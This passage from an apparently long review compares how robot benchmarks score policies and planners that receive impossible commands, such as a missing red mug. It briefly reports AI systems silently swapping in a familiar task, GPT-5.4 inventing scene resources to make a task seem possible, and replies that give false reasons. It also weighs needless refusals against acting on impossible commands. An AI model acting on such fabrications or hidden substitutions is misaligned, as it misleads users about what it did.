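| GPT-4o check and ordinary policy | 65.2% | 64.3% | 0.9 points |
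| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% | 6.6 points |

RationalVLA performed best overall, but the impossible command reduced its performance more than that of the system with the GPT-4o check. This suggests that a separate check can preserve performance on the next task at least as well as a trained rejection. The evidence is indirect because Song and colleagues score the tasks that follow the impossible command, not the rejection itself.

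RationalVLA's replies are also less informative than IVA's. Its training template is an apology that repeats the command without giving a reason, as in "Sorry, I can not lift the blue block". Someone who asked for the grape in the cup would learn that the robot won't do it, but not that the cup is missing.

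## Failing is not refusing: ConflictVLA-Bench

Most VLAs can't reply in words as IVA does, so we can only judge how they respond to a missing object by what the arm does. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene and gave the usual command to pick it up and place it in the basket. The arm reached for the spot where the bottle normally stands and grasped at the air.

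An ordinary test would score this as a failure because no salad dressing ended up in the basket. It would give the same score to an arm that stayed still because the bottle wasn't there. *ConflictVLA-Bench*, which Hou, Wu and Chang released in September 2026, compares the arm's movements as well as the outcomes, so testers can tell the two cases apart.

### Why the arm reaches for an empty spot

Zhou and colleagues worked with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks commonly used to test VLAs. Its test scenes have the same objects and commands as the training scenes, with slightly different starting positions, so a policy can do well by repeating movements it has learned. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the command with "xxx", it still reached for the salad dressing. They show these failures in pictures but don't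 report how often each one occurred.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, identify two shortcuts that could explain the empty grasp. They tested six VLAs on LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they kept a familiar scene but requested a different object in it, which had stood elsewhere in its own training scenes. Some policies went to the place of the scene's usual task (the scene shortcut). Others went to where the requested object had stood in training, although it was no longer there (the instruction shortcut). In a second test, they kept the command but swapped the requested object's position with another object's.

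| Policy | New request: closed at the place of the scene's usual task | New request: closed where the requested object stood in training | Object moved: closed at its old place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 100% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 60.5% |

If the salad dressing is missing and everything else is familiar, both shortcuts lead to the same empty spot, so the removal test can't show which one a policy uses.

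Only π0.5 ever reached the moved object, in 42 of 200 episodes. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues stopped parts of the model from reading the command. On a stricter count, the unmodified model reached moved objects 29 times. This fell to 0 when its image-processing part couldn't read the command, and rose to 64 when its action-producing part couldn't read it directly. So π0.5 uses information about where the object is, but a memorised location usually outweighs it. The object was always somewhere in the scene, so these tests don't show whether the model represents that an object is absent.

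Training may give a policy little reason to use the command at all. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained one policy with commands and another on images alone. On 24 simulated manipulation tasks, the image-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the one that received commands. The researchers explain this with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

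The left side is how much information the command ℓ and the action a share once the scene v is known. The right side is how uncertain the command still is given the scene. If every training scene with a salad dressing bottle comes with a command to fetch it, that uncertainty is zero, and the command gives a policy no extra information about which action to take.

The results on LIBERO fit this account. In three of its four suites, each scene goes with one task, and the image-only policy succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of episodes. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and the image-only policy succeeded in 9.8% of episodes, about what choosing among the ten tasks at random would give. The policy with commands succeeded in 97.4%.

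Policies trained with commands can sometimes succeed without them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran released VLAs without commands on all four suites. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of episodes, down from 97.1% with commands, while π0 fell from 94.2% to 18.5%.

### Pairing a valid command with a conflicting one

Hou, Wu and Chang kept the scenes from 40 LIBERO tasks but rewrote each command so that it relied on a false assumption. The table describes their four families of conflict, with invented example commands based on the task "put the bowl on the plate".

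| Family | What is wrong | Illustrative command |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-internal | The command contradicts itself | Put the bowl on the plate without moving the bowl |
| Object grounding | The command names something that isn't there | Put the teapot on the plate |
| Spatial relation | The objects are there, but not where the command places them | Put the bowl from inside the drawer on the plate (the bowl is on the table) |
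| Physical feasibility | The objects are there, but the action can't be done | Put the stove on the plate |

Within each family, a command can have one or more manipulation steps and one or more conflicting elements. The researchers inspected every case and discarded invalid ones, such as a command whose supposedly missing object was in the scene. This left 1,413 conflicting commands. Each appears with and without a prompt to check the command's premises, for 2,826 tasks in total.

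Eight VLAs ran every task from five starting states, for 14,130 runs each. Each run had a matched control, in which the same policy received the original, valid command with the same starting state and prompt setting. For the teapot command, the control shows that the policy can put the bowl on the plate, but not that it would recognise a teapot if there were one.

### One pair of runs, step by step

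The outcome measures are simple averages over N pairs:

success on valid commands = (1/N) Σ yᵢ⁺

original goal completed despite the conflict = (1/N) Σ yᵢ⁻

In the bowl example, yᵢ⁺ is 1 if the bowl ends up on the plate after the valid command, and yᵢ⁻ is 1 if it ends up there after the conflicting one. The average of yᵢ⁺ minus the average of yᵢ⁻ is the drop in success that the conflict causes.

Three further measures compare the arm's movements in the two runs:

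target approach = (d₀⁻ − dₘᵢₙ⁻) / (d₀⁺ − dₘᵢₙ⁺)

trajectory similarity = exp[−D / (0.10 m × L)]

action suppression = 1 − I⁻ / I⁺

Here d₀ is the gripper's starting distance from the object that the original task requires it to move, and dₘᵢₙ is its smallest distance from that object. D is the sum of the distances between matched points on the two paths, where the matching allows for one arm moving faster than the other. L is the number of matched pairs, so D/L is the average gap. I is the average size of the movement commands, excluding the gripper. The researchers limit target approach and action suppression to values between 0 and 1.

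The paper doesn't work through a pair of runs, so this example is invented. The policy first gets the valid command and puts the bowl on the plate. It then gets the teapot command, reaches towards the bowl and misses it.

| | Valid command | Teapot command |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distance from the bowl | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Closest distance | 2 cm | 6 cm |
| Average size of movement commands | 2.0 | 1.8 |
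| Bowl on the plate | Yes | No |

The target approach is (30 − 6) / (30 − 2), or 86%. If the paths are 5 cm apart on average, the trajectory similarity is exp(−0.5), or 61%. The action suppression is 1 − 1.8/2.0, or 10%. The arm covered most of the distance to the bowl and moved almost as vigorously as before, although the outcome alone might look like a refusal. An arm that stayed still would have a target approach of 0% and an action suppression of 100%.

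### Results with invalid commands

The table gives the results without the premise-checking prompt. The last two columns average over all four families.

| Policy | Valid commands completed | Original goal completed, all conflicts | Original goal completed, absent objects | Target approach | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 32.0% | 76.5% | 27.6% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 45.2% | 85.2% | 10.2% |
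| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 66.0% | 86.9% | 8.0% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 60.2% | 88.5% | 9.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 78.5% | 86.9% | 10.1% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 76.4% | 89.6% | 13.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 79.0% | 89.4% | 6.7% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 6.9% |

When the command named something absent, the policies still completed the original goal in 64.3% of cases on average, compared with 89.8% in the matched controls. They did so by substituting the original target for the absent one. On average, they approached the original target in 92.3% of cases, so even the runs that failed must often have come close to it.

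A policy that never received the command might do about the same. The image-only policy that Lian and colleagues trained averages 71.4% over LIBERO's four suites. The comparison is rough, because that is a different model and Hou, Wu and Chang may not have an equal number of conflicting commands from each suite. They also don't report results by suite. Separate results for LIBERO-Goal would be especially useful, because a policy needs the command there to select the right task.

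Self-contradictory commands had even less effect. On average, the policies completed the original goal in 69.9% of these cases, and π0.5 did so in 93.8%, compared with 95.0% on the matched valid commands. The averages were about 51% for false spatial relations and about 47% for physically impossible actions.

The lower figures don't necessarily mean that the policies detected these conflicts more often. A command to put the stove on the plate names a different object in the scene, and the arm may have gone to that object instead. Jang and colleagues found that two GR00T policies readily follow such a change of wording. Given the command for another possible task in the same LIBERO-Goal kitchen, they completed it in 92% and 96% of episodes. Average action suppression was only about 11% to 13% in every family, so the arm didn't move much less when the completion rate was lower.

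### Failed persistence

Of the eight policies, OpenVLA completed the fewest original goals under conflict. If testers counted every failure as a refusal, it would look like the best policy. But it was also one of the weakest at valid tasks, so some of its failures could be due to a lack of skill rather than refusal.

To reduce this problem, Hou, Wu and Chang look separately at pairs in which the policy completed the valid task but failed to reach the same goal under conflict. They call it failed persistence when a policy keeps pursuing the original goal but doesn't achieve it. The first column of figures gives the share of pairs with a successful control that ended in failure under conflict, and the other columns describe those failed runs. Early similarity is trajectory similarity over the first 20 actions.

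| Policy | Failed under conflict | Target approach | Early similarity | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.7% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 37.0% |
| π0-FAST | 50.2% | 74.1% | 84.5% | 17.8% |
| π0 | 41.6% | 68.8% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 34.9% | 67.7% | 75.0% | 19.9% |
| UniVLA | 34.5% | 70.2% | 80.6% | 20.1% |
| VLA-JEPA | 30.5% | 67.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 28.7% | 64.0% | 69.4% | 19.3% |
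| π0.5 | 23.0% | 58.6% | 65.3% | 19.2% |

In the failed runs, the gripper still covered well over half of the usual approach distance on average, but this varied widely. For every policy, the gripper covered about 90% or more of the usual distance in at least a quarter of the failed runs, while in others the arm stayed well away from the object. The researchers set no cut-off for failed persistence, so they don't report what share of failures it accounts for.

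High early similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because two arms that start in the same place can't be far apart after a few movements. If the arm in the control run averaged 4 cm from its starting point during its first 20 actions, a motionless arm would score exp(−0.4), or 67%, which is higher than π0.5's average in the table. The paper doesn't report a motionless arm's score, which would be a useful baseline.

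Target approach has a similar weakness. Objects on a small table are close together, so an arm heading for the plate may also get closer to the bowl. Running the policy with a valid command for a different object would show how much approach happens by accident.

A low target-approach score also doesn't show that the robot stopped acting. The outcome measures check only the original goal, so they don't detect when a policy does something else. Jang and colleagues check every goal in the scene. When they gave one GR00T policy an empty command, it completed the scene's designated task in 6.5% of episodes but completed some task in 63.0%. Adding this check to ConflictVLA-Bench would show in how many of the failures under conflict the robot completed a different unrequested task.

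### Asking the policy to check the premises

In the second prompt condition, the command follows an instruction to check the command's premises and hold back if there is a conflict. A useful prompt would lower completion under conflict without changing success on valid commands.

For the two policies below, the prompt lowered both. The figures with the prompt come from subtracting the published reductions.

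| Policy and command | Without prompt | With prompt | Reduction in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, valid | 78.7% | 58.5% | 20.2 | 26% |
| OpenVLA, conflicting | 22.5% | 17.1% | 5.4 | 24% |
| π0-FAST, valid | 83.4% | 44.6% | 38.8 | 47% |
| π0-FAST, conflicting | 44.8% | 24.0% | 20.8 | 46% |

Each policy lost about the same share of its successes whether or not the command was valid, as we would expect if the extra words disrupted the policy. Someone who tested only conflicting commands could have mistaken π0-FAST's 20.8-point reduction for better judgement.

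The other six policies showed smaller or opposing changes. None of the eight policies changed in the intended direction on all four movement measures (target approach, early similarity, full trajectory similarity and action suppression).

Prompting worked much better on RoboAbstention's planners than on VLAs. VLAs learn from commands paired with movements, so a sentence about checking premises may be little more than unfamiliar text to them. The "do not move" prefix that Jang and colleagues tested also had uneven effects on ordinary commands, cutting SmolVLA's success rate from 75.5% to 1.0% while π0.5's stayed at 96.0%.

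### What can a policy do instead of speaking?

A policy that outputs only movements can refuse a command only by holding still, so researchers have to decide how much it can move and still count as holding still. Jang and colleagues count a robot as not having started if it completes no task, touches nothing and keeps its gripper within 5 cm of where it began.

The definition matters for the policies trained to hold still when the command was empty or meaningless. Across those inputs, all three versions touched nothing in at least 98% of episodes. But the arm stayed within 5 cm in 87.5% to 100% of episodes for one version and in only 1% to 57% for another, depending on the input. Both would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that checked only for contact. A slow drift may be harmless over an empty table, but it could knock over a full glass nearby.

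Most policies also get little training in holding still, because they learn from demonstrations of completed tasks. Some developers delete the moments when the arm doesn't move from the data.

Stopping partway through a task may be harder still. *DeRail* (2026) fine-tuned a policy on the command "remain still" and then switched to that command mid-task. The policy often failed to stop, and it tended to grasp an object if the gripper was already close to it. *DeRail* suggests that the sight of a gripper next to an object prompts the next step of a familiar movement. ConflictVLA-Bench gives the policy the conflicting command from the start, so it doesn't test whether a robot can stop when it discovers the problem later.

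A separate program can hold the arm still instead. Jang and colleagues tested a gate that compares the first movements the policy produces for the actual command with those it produces for an empty one. If the two are nearly the same, the gate treats the command as specifying no task and blocks the arm. With five of six policies, it blocked nearly all empty or meaningless inputs and wrongly blocked at most 5% of ordinary commands. With the sixth, π0.5, it wrongly blocked 22%.

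This gate measures whether the command changes the robot's movement, not whether the requested object exists. "Put the teapot on the plate" could change the movement a great deal even if there is no teapot. The researchers report that none of their methods stopped the robot from starting on normal-sounding commands it couldn't carry out.

Hou, Wu and Chang would treat a run as showing refusal only if the policy can do the valid task and the conflict reduces the behaviour associated with that task across several measures together. This is a sensible standard for a policy that can't explain its actions, but they don't claim that meeting it would prove that the model had recognised the conflict. Meeting it wouldn't help the user much either, since an arm that stays still because the teapot is missing looks the same as one that has crashed.

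### Is the familiar task a sensible guess?

Some of the completed goals might be defensible. If a person says "put the dish on the plate" and the only object that could match is a bowl, they probably mean the bowl. The 2018 RoboCup@Home rules and the IVA test by Hsieh and colleagues reward guesses like this, but ConflictVLA-Bench would count putting the bowl on the plate as continued pursuit of an invalid goal.

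But the policies also complete familiar tasks when there is no mistaken word to interpret. When Jang and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty command, it completed some task in 94.0% of episodes. It usually put the bowl on the plate. In the same kitchen, their own version of GR00T most often put the wine bottle on the rack. When they gave the two GR00T policies commands like "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", the policies completed some ordinary task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

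Policies can also default to a familiar task when the command is feasible. Fang and colleagues gave VLAs new but feasible commands in familiar LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT did what the command asked in 0.4% of episodes and completed the scene's original task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. The object the user wanted was there, so this behavior can't be explained as a charitable reading of an impossible command.

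In one set of these scenes, Fang and colleagues then removed the object that the original task used. Average success on the new commands rose from 20% to 40%, which suggests that the familiar object had been drawing the arm away. Hou, Wu and Chang always leave the original task's object in place, so the same effect may partly explain the 64.3% for absent objects.

Testers could distinguish guessing from habit by varying how close the wrong word is to the right one. With only a bowl on the table, a policy that was interpreting the command should put the bowl on the plate more often when the user says "dish" than when the user says "elephant". If it did so equally often for both, it would be moving the bowl out of habit. Even a good guess would still be a silent substitution, because the policy cannot tell the user that it moved the bowl instead.

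## How the evaluations classify the same behaviour

Silently moving the bowl counts against a policy in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, but under Matamoros and colleagues' 2018 rules for RoboCup@Home, a robot could earn most of the points for an erroneous command by making a substitution without saying so. Several other evaluations also differ in what they credit, and the differences are easiest to see when the command and the scene stay the same.

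### The red mug under five sets of rules

Suppose someone tells a robot to bring the red mug from the kitchen table. The house has no red mug, but a clean blue one is on the table. The table below applies the rules of five evaluations to nine things the robot might do. "Undecided" means that the published rules don't determine the score. "Movement only" means that speech isn't scored and the arm's movements are compared with those in a matched control, here a command to bring the blue mug.

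| What the robot does | RoboCup@Home 2018 | RoboAbstention | VLN-NF | IVA test | ConflictVLA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, then reports that there is no red mug | 20 of 120 | Pass | Credit, depending on the search | Undecided | Movement only |
| Says only "I can't do that" | 0 | Pass | No such answer | Undecided | Movement only |
| Asks "which mug do you mean?" | 0, unless it leads to a solution | Pass | No such answer | Undecided | Movement only |
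| Says there is no red mug and offers the blue one | 20, plus 100 if the referees accept it as a solution | Pass | No such answer | Pass | Movement only |
| Brings the blue mug and says nothing | 100, if the referees find it reasonable | Fail | Fail | Fail | Counts as completing the original goal |
| Tries to pick up a red mug | 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Movement only |
| Claims to have brought the red mug | 0 | Undecided | Fail | Fail | Movement only |
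| Never stops searching | 0 | Depends on how the plan ends | Little or none | Undecided | Movement only |
| Reaches for the blue mug and drops it | 0 | Fail, because of the plan | No handling of objects | Fail | Failed persistence |

The strangest gap is in the IVA column, where Hsieh and colleagues' rules for a plausible missing object cover only redirecting the command and attempting something impossible. A robot that says "there is no red mug" and stops has done neither, so its reply has no defined score, even though it is true and useful. The same kind of reply would earn full credit if the user had asked for an implausible object, such as an elephant.

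RoboAbstention has a smaller gap, since a reply such as "here is your red mug" is neither a plan nor an abstention. This matters little there because the planners only describe what they would do, but it would matter a great deal on a robot that reports its results to someone in another room.

VLN-NF allows only "found" and "not found". It treats the blue mug as irrelevant because, as Su and colleagues note, describing an object wrongly amounts to describing one that isn't there. This makes the scoring easy to automate, but a robot gets no credit for mentioning the blue mug.

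Now suppose that the red mug is on the table after all.

| What the robot does | RoboCup@Home 2018 | RoboAbstention | VLN-NF | IVA test | ConflictVLA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the red mug | 50 of 50 | Not tested | Credit for finding it, depending on the search | Pass | Successful control |
| Drops the red mug | 0 | Not tested | No handling of objects | Fail | Failed control |
| Says there is no red mug | 0 | Not tested | Fail | Fail | Failed control |

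Only VLN-NF separates false refusals from clumsiness, because it doesn't test object handling. If a policy fails the control, ConflictVLA-Bench excludes the pair from its analysis of failed runs. This keeps out policies that can't do the task, but it also removes cases where a policy holds still for a valid command. If a policy froze half the time regardless of the command, the analysis would exclude the pairs where it froze on the control and keep the rest. ConflictVLA-Bench reports success on valid commands separately, so readers would at least see that something was wrong.

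RoboEval isn't in the tables because each of its tasks has its own conditions, and none of its published tasks involves a missing mug. A red-mug task could require the robot to go to the kitchen, check for the mug, return to the user and say something that matches "no red mug". A robot that only said "I can't do that" would fail. Trying to pick up the mug would count as a robot execution error, and an endless search would time out and count as a Python error.

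RoboEval can also check where the robot speaks. A program that announced in the empty kitchen that the mug was missing would fail, because the user wouldn't hear it. This kind of mistake is common in ordinary tasks. Hu and colleagues found that programs mostly failed their conditions by speaking in the wrong place or by getting the first or last action wrong. These two problems made up all of GPT-4's task completion errors and about two-thirds of PaLM 2's.

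### Reading the same reply differently

Even with fixed rules, someone has to interpret each reply. Yeke and colleagues tested four language models as judges on the 200 responses that people had labelled for RoboAbstention. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Agreement with the final labels | Responses it called abstentions | Apparent abstention rate |
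|---|---|---|---|
| People, after discussion | | 53 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 97.5% | 54 | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 96.0% | 57 | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 63 | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 65 | 32.5% |

All four judges agree with people at least 94% of the time, but their errors are mostly in the same direction, so choosing Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-5.4 Mini would have raised the measured abstention rate by more than five points without any change in the planners. Yeke and colleagues chose the judge that came closest to the human labels, but another benchmark with a different judge could report a noticeably higher rate for the same replies.

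The judge's instructions count a planner as acting if it mentions a limitation but proposes a workaround, and as abstaining if it puts a question inside an otherwise complete plan, since the question suggests hesitation. On a robot, a planner that asks such a question has abstained only if the software waits for an answer. If the software sends the plan to the motors while the question is still playing, the robot starts acting before the user can answer.

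None of this tests whether the planner gives the right reason. The reply "I can't bring the red mug because it is too hot" would pass even if the kitchen had no red mug. The robot has avoided a pointless grasp, but the user may now believe there is a mug and wait for it to cool. Checking the reason would be fairly easy in RoboAbstention because the software chooses the missing object. The judge would only have to check whether the reply identifies that object as missing.

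### Should a robot search before it refuses?

RoboAbstention counts some proposals to search as failures, while VLN-NF penalises a robot that reports absence without searching. The contrast is slightly smaller than it looks, because RoboAbstention's judge is instructed to count other proposals to search as abstention, such as when a planner says it can't see a coffee mug and would scan the area for one. But if a planner says it will scan the desk for a missing note and pick it up once found, the judge counts that as acting, and the response falls in the "search and act" group of failures.

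On a real robot, those two plans would begin with the same movements. If there is no note, neither plan should end with a grasp, provided the second robot waits until it has found the note. The plans score differently because of a few words about what the robot would do after finding it.

The second plan could reasonably be counted as a failure because it has no step for when the search fails. If other software turned it into a program without adding that step, the robot would go on to try to grasp an object it hadn't found. Searching a workshop for a rubber duck would also usually waste the user's time.

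Yeke and colleagues define their categories for a robot with a camera and a gripper, but in the prompt they also tell the planner that it can navigate locally and reposition itself, and that it can inspect the current scene only through the image provided. Moving and looking again could be a reasonable response to that prompt.

A plan that only searches already passes. If every proposal to search earned credit, a planner could get full marks on all 1,250 missing-object commands by replying "I would look around for it" each time, without detecting that anything was missing.

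VLN-NF's main measure gives no credit for answering "not found" at the door, even if the answer is right. Su and colleagues also report the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the right room and makes the right decision, and this measure gives the early answer full credit. Readers comparing navigation systems therefore have to check which measure they are looking at.

The evaluations disagree largely because they define "missing" differently. Yeke and colleagues count an object as missing if it isn't in the observed scene, while Su and colleagues require it to be absent from the room. A robot can say "I can't see a red mug from here" after one look, but it needs to search before saying "there is no red mug in the kitchen". A fair score would depend on whether the robot has inspected enough to support its claim, so a planner with one photograph could get credit for the first statement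 but not the second.

Evaluations could also reasonably pass a plan that searches first, as long as it includes what the robot will do if it finds nothing. For example, "I'll check the table and the worktop, and come back to you if the mug isn't there" doesn't commit the robot to anything impossible. RoboEval can already require the search, and Hu and colleagues list failing to visit every necessary place as a type of task completion error.

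Searching also complicates the movement measures. A robot arm that has to move its camera to look behind the kettle may get close to the blue mug and move almost as much as it would to fetch the mug. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, that search could look like failed persistence. The policies tested there were probably not searching, since the early parts of their paths closely followed the familiar task. For a robot that does search, though, testers would need to record the camera's view as well as the arm's path.

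The competition's limit of five minutes per command is crude, but some limit on searching is necessary because a user will wait only so long for a mug.

### When is another mug good enough?

One case in the competition rules gives some support to both sides of the argument about alternatives. A robot has to move the orange juice from the fridge to the dinner table, but the fridge holds only apple juice and milk, and the orange juice is at the stove. According to Matamoros and colleagues, the robot may either go back and explain that the fridge has no orange juice, or search the kitchen for the juice and deliver it.

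Delivering the orange juice from the stove gives the user what they asked for, since they were wrong only about its location. Bringing the apple juice from the fridge instead would be a guess about what they are willing to drink. The 2018 score sheet for the hardest test has a single line for solving an erroneous command, so the referees have to draw this distinction themselves. An automatic benchmark could easily separate the two cases by recording whether the robot brought the named object from another place or brought a different object.

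The argument for rewarding alternatives is that people give commands for a reason. If someone asks for a red mug because they want tea, offering the clean blue one beside the kettle is more useful than just reporting correctly that there is no red mug. The offer also saves a round of conversation, which helps when the user is upstairs.

A benchmark can check that the red mug is absent far more easily than it can check that the user would accept the blue one. The user might need the red mug for a photograph, or the blue one might belong to a flatmate. Human referees can judge such cases, but an automatic test has to fix one correct alternative in advance. That works in the single-task scenes of the IVA test, but in a cluttered kitchen there might be six acceptable answers and several bad ones.

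Rewarding resourcefulness can also encourage models to make things up. Yeke and colleagues describe one failure in which GPT-5.4 treated a bowl as a candle and a nearby can as a source of matches, then described lighting the candle. They count 105 failures in which the model invented an interpretation of the scene or a hidden resource to make the task possible. These would be hard to reject under a scheme that checked only whether the robot had tried to find another way.

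It seems better to score reporting the problem separately from offering an alternative. The robot would get credit for recognising that the red mug is missing and telling the user. It could then get further credit for an alternative if the user or a referee judged it to be good. A robot that silently brought the blue mug would lose the credit for reporting, however good the substitute was.

Whether the robot should wait for permission depends on how easily the user can undo its choice. It can carry a blue mug upstairs and explain the change, since the user can easily refuse the mug, but it should ask before pouring the last of the milk into it. The competition has one related rule, in a test where robots put groceries next to similar items in a cupboard. If the cupboard has nothing similar, the robot must clearly state how it has decided to solve the problem, but the score sheet gives no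 points for doing so.

### Three planners and 100 commands

Disagreements about how to label single replies affect the final scores, but the choice of summary measure can change the ranking even when everybody agrees on the labels. In a hypothetical test of 100 commands, 20 are impossible. Planner A refuses all 100 commands and planner B acts on all 100. Planner C correctly refuses 15 of the impossible commands and wrongly refuses 8 of the possible ones. The robot in this example always succeeds when it acts on a possible command.

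| Measure | How C's score is calculated | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate on impossible commands | 15 / 20 | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Success on possible commands | 72 / 80 | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | (15 + 72) / 100 | 20% | 80% | 87% |
| Balanced average | (75% + 90%) / 2 | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |

Planner A scores highest on the only measure that RoboAbstention reports. Planner B scores highest on an ordinary robot benchmark, where every command is possible. Planner C scores highest on both overall accuracy and the balanced average, but the size of its lead over B depends on the measure. B is only seven points behind on overall accuracy, which makes it look competent even though it has never noticed a missing object. On the balanced average, B scores the same as a planner that does nothing.

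Hsieh and colleagues use a balanced average in their combined score. This average doesn't depend on how many impossible commands the testers included, whereas overall accuracy depends on it heavily. The next table shows this effect by changing only the mixture of commands and keeping each planner's behaviour the same.

| Share of commands that are impossible | Overall accuracy of A | Overall accuracy of B | Overall accuracy of C |
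|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 89.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 76.5% |

C is more accurate than B only when more than about 12% of the commands are impossible, and less accurate than A when more than 78% are. VLN-NF pairs every possible command with an impossible one, so accuracy and the balanced average are equal there. In a home where one command in a hundred is impossible, B, which never checks anything, would be right most often.

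That still doesn't settle which planner to buy, because the two kinds of error aren't equally bad. If one command in a hundred is impossible, 10,000 commands would include 100 impossible ones. B would act on all 100, while C would act on 25 and wrongly refuse 990 possible commands. C is the better choice only if acting on an impossible command is more than about 13 times as bad as a needless refusal. A wasted trip to the kitchen probably isn't that bad, but putting somebody's medicine in the wrong cup easily could be.

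With the original 20 impossible commands, C's win depends much less on the penalties. Under CATWAY's penalties (3 points for acting on an infeasible command, 4 for refusing a clear one), A would collect 320 points, B 60 and C 47. C still has the lowest total, but not by much, because its eight false refusals account for 32 of its points.

The balanced average doesn't show how often a refusal is justified, which users would notice quickly. In the original example, C refuses 23 commands, and 15 of those refusals (65%) are correct. In the home where one command in a hundred is impossible, only 7% of its refusals would be correct. People would soon learn to repeat the command, perhaps even when the mug really was missing.

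Scoring commands in pairs, as AgentAbstain does for software agents, separates the three planners more sharply. A and B would score zero, because each fails one half of every pair. If C's errors on the two halves were independent, C would handle both halves correctly in about 68% of pairs.

The earlier disagreement about replies adds to these differences. Suppose that 6 of C's 15 correct abstentions are plain reports that the object is missing, 5 are bare refusals, and 4 report the missing object and offer the right alternative. RoboAbstention would accept all 15. The 2018 competition would give points for explaining the error in 10 cases. If all the missing objects are plausible ones, the IVA rules accept 4 and leave the other 11 undecided, so C's balanced average could be anywhere from 55% to 82.5%. A published score of 82.5% would be hard to interpret without the separate figures and the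 rules for labelling replies.

### What a useful report contains

None of these evaluations asked the people giving the commands which replies they found helpful. In practice, a reply should let the user decide what to do next. For the red mug, a good reply might be: "I couldn't find a red mug. I checked the kitchen table and the worktop, but I couldn't see inside the dishwasher. I haven't moved anything. There's a clean blue mug on the table. Would you like that one?"

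The first sentence identifies what is missing, which also lets the user catch a misunderstanding, for example if they had asked for a red *rug*. One of the sample replies in the improved prompts that Yeke and colleagues tested does this well. The robot says that it can't pick up the red mug because it doesn't see one in the scene, and it makes no claim about the rest of the house.

Research on explaining refusals predates language-model planners. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2013), Raman, Lignos and colleagues translated English instructions into formal logic and tried to construct a controller guaranteed to satisfy them. When no such controller existed, the system showed the user which part of the instructions was responsible. This is more helpful than rejecting the instructions as a whole, but it relies on a formal model of what the robot and its surroundings can do.

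A specific reason also gives the user a chance to fix the problem. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) proposed that a robot should check several conditions before accepting a command, including whether it knows how to do the task, is able to, and ought to. In one example, a small robot refuses to walk forward because there is no support ahead. The person promises to catch it, and the robot agrees to walk. If the robot had said only "I can't do that", the person wouldn't have known what to promise.

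The user needs the second part of the reply, where the robot looked, to judge how reliable the first part is. "Not found" means very little if the robot never reached the kitchen. Mentioning the dishwasher is as useful as mentioning the table, because the user then knows where to look next. The robot's software needs to record the places it has inspected so that a language model doesn't make up a plausible list.

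What the robot has already done matters most when a command has several steps. If a user asks it to wash the blue mug and put it next to the red one, the robot may wash the blue mug before discovering that there is no red one. The user then needs to know that a wet mug is by the sink. *ConflictVLA-Bench* includes multi-step commands with a false assumption in only one step, but its policies can't report which steps they completed.

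Alternatives should come from things the robot has observed. The robot can safely say "There's a clean blue mug on the table" if its camera saw the mug a moment ago, but it should present "there's probably one in the cupboard" as a suggestion for a further search. One or two options are usually enough, because listing every cup in the kitchen could take as long as the user would need to walk downstairs.
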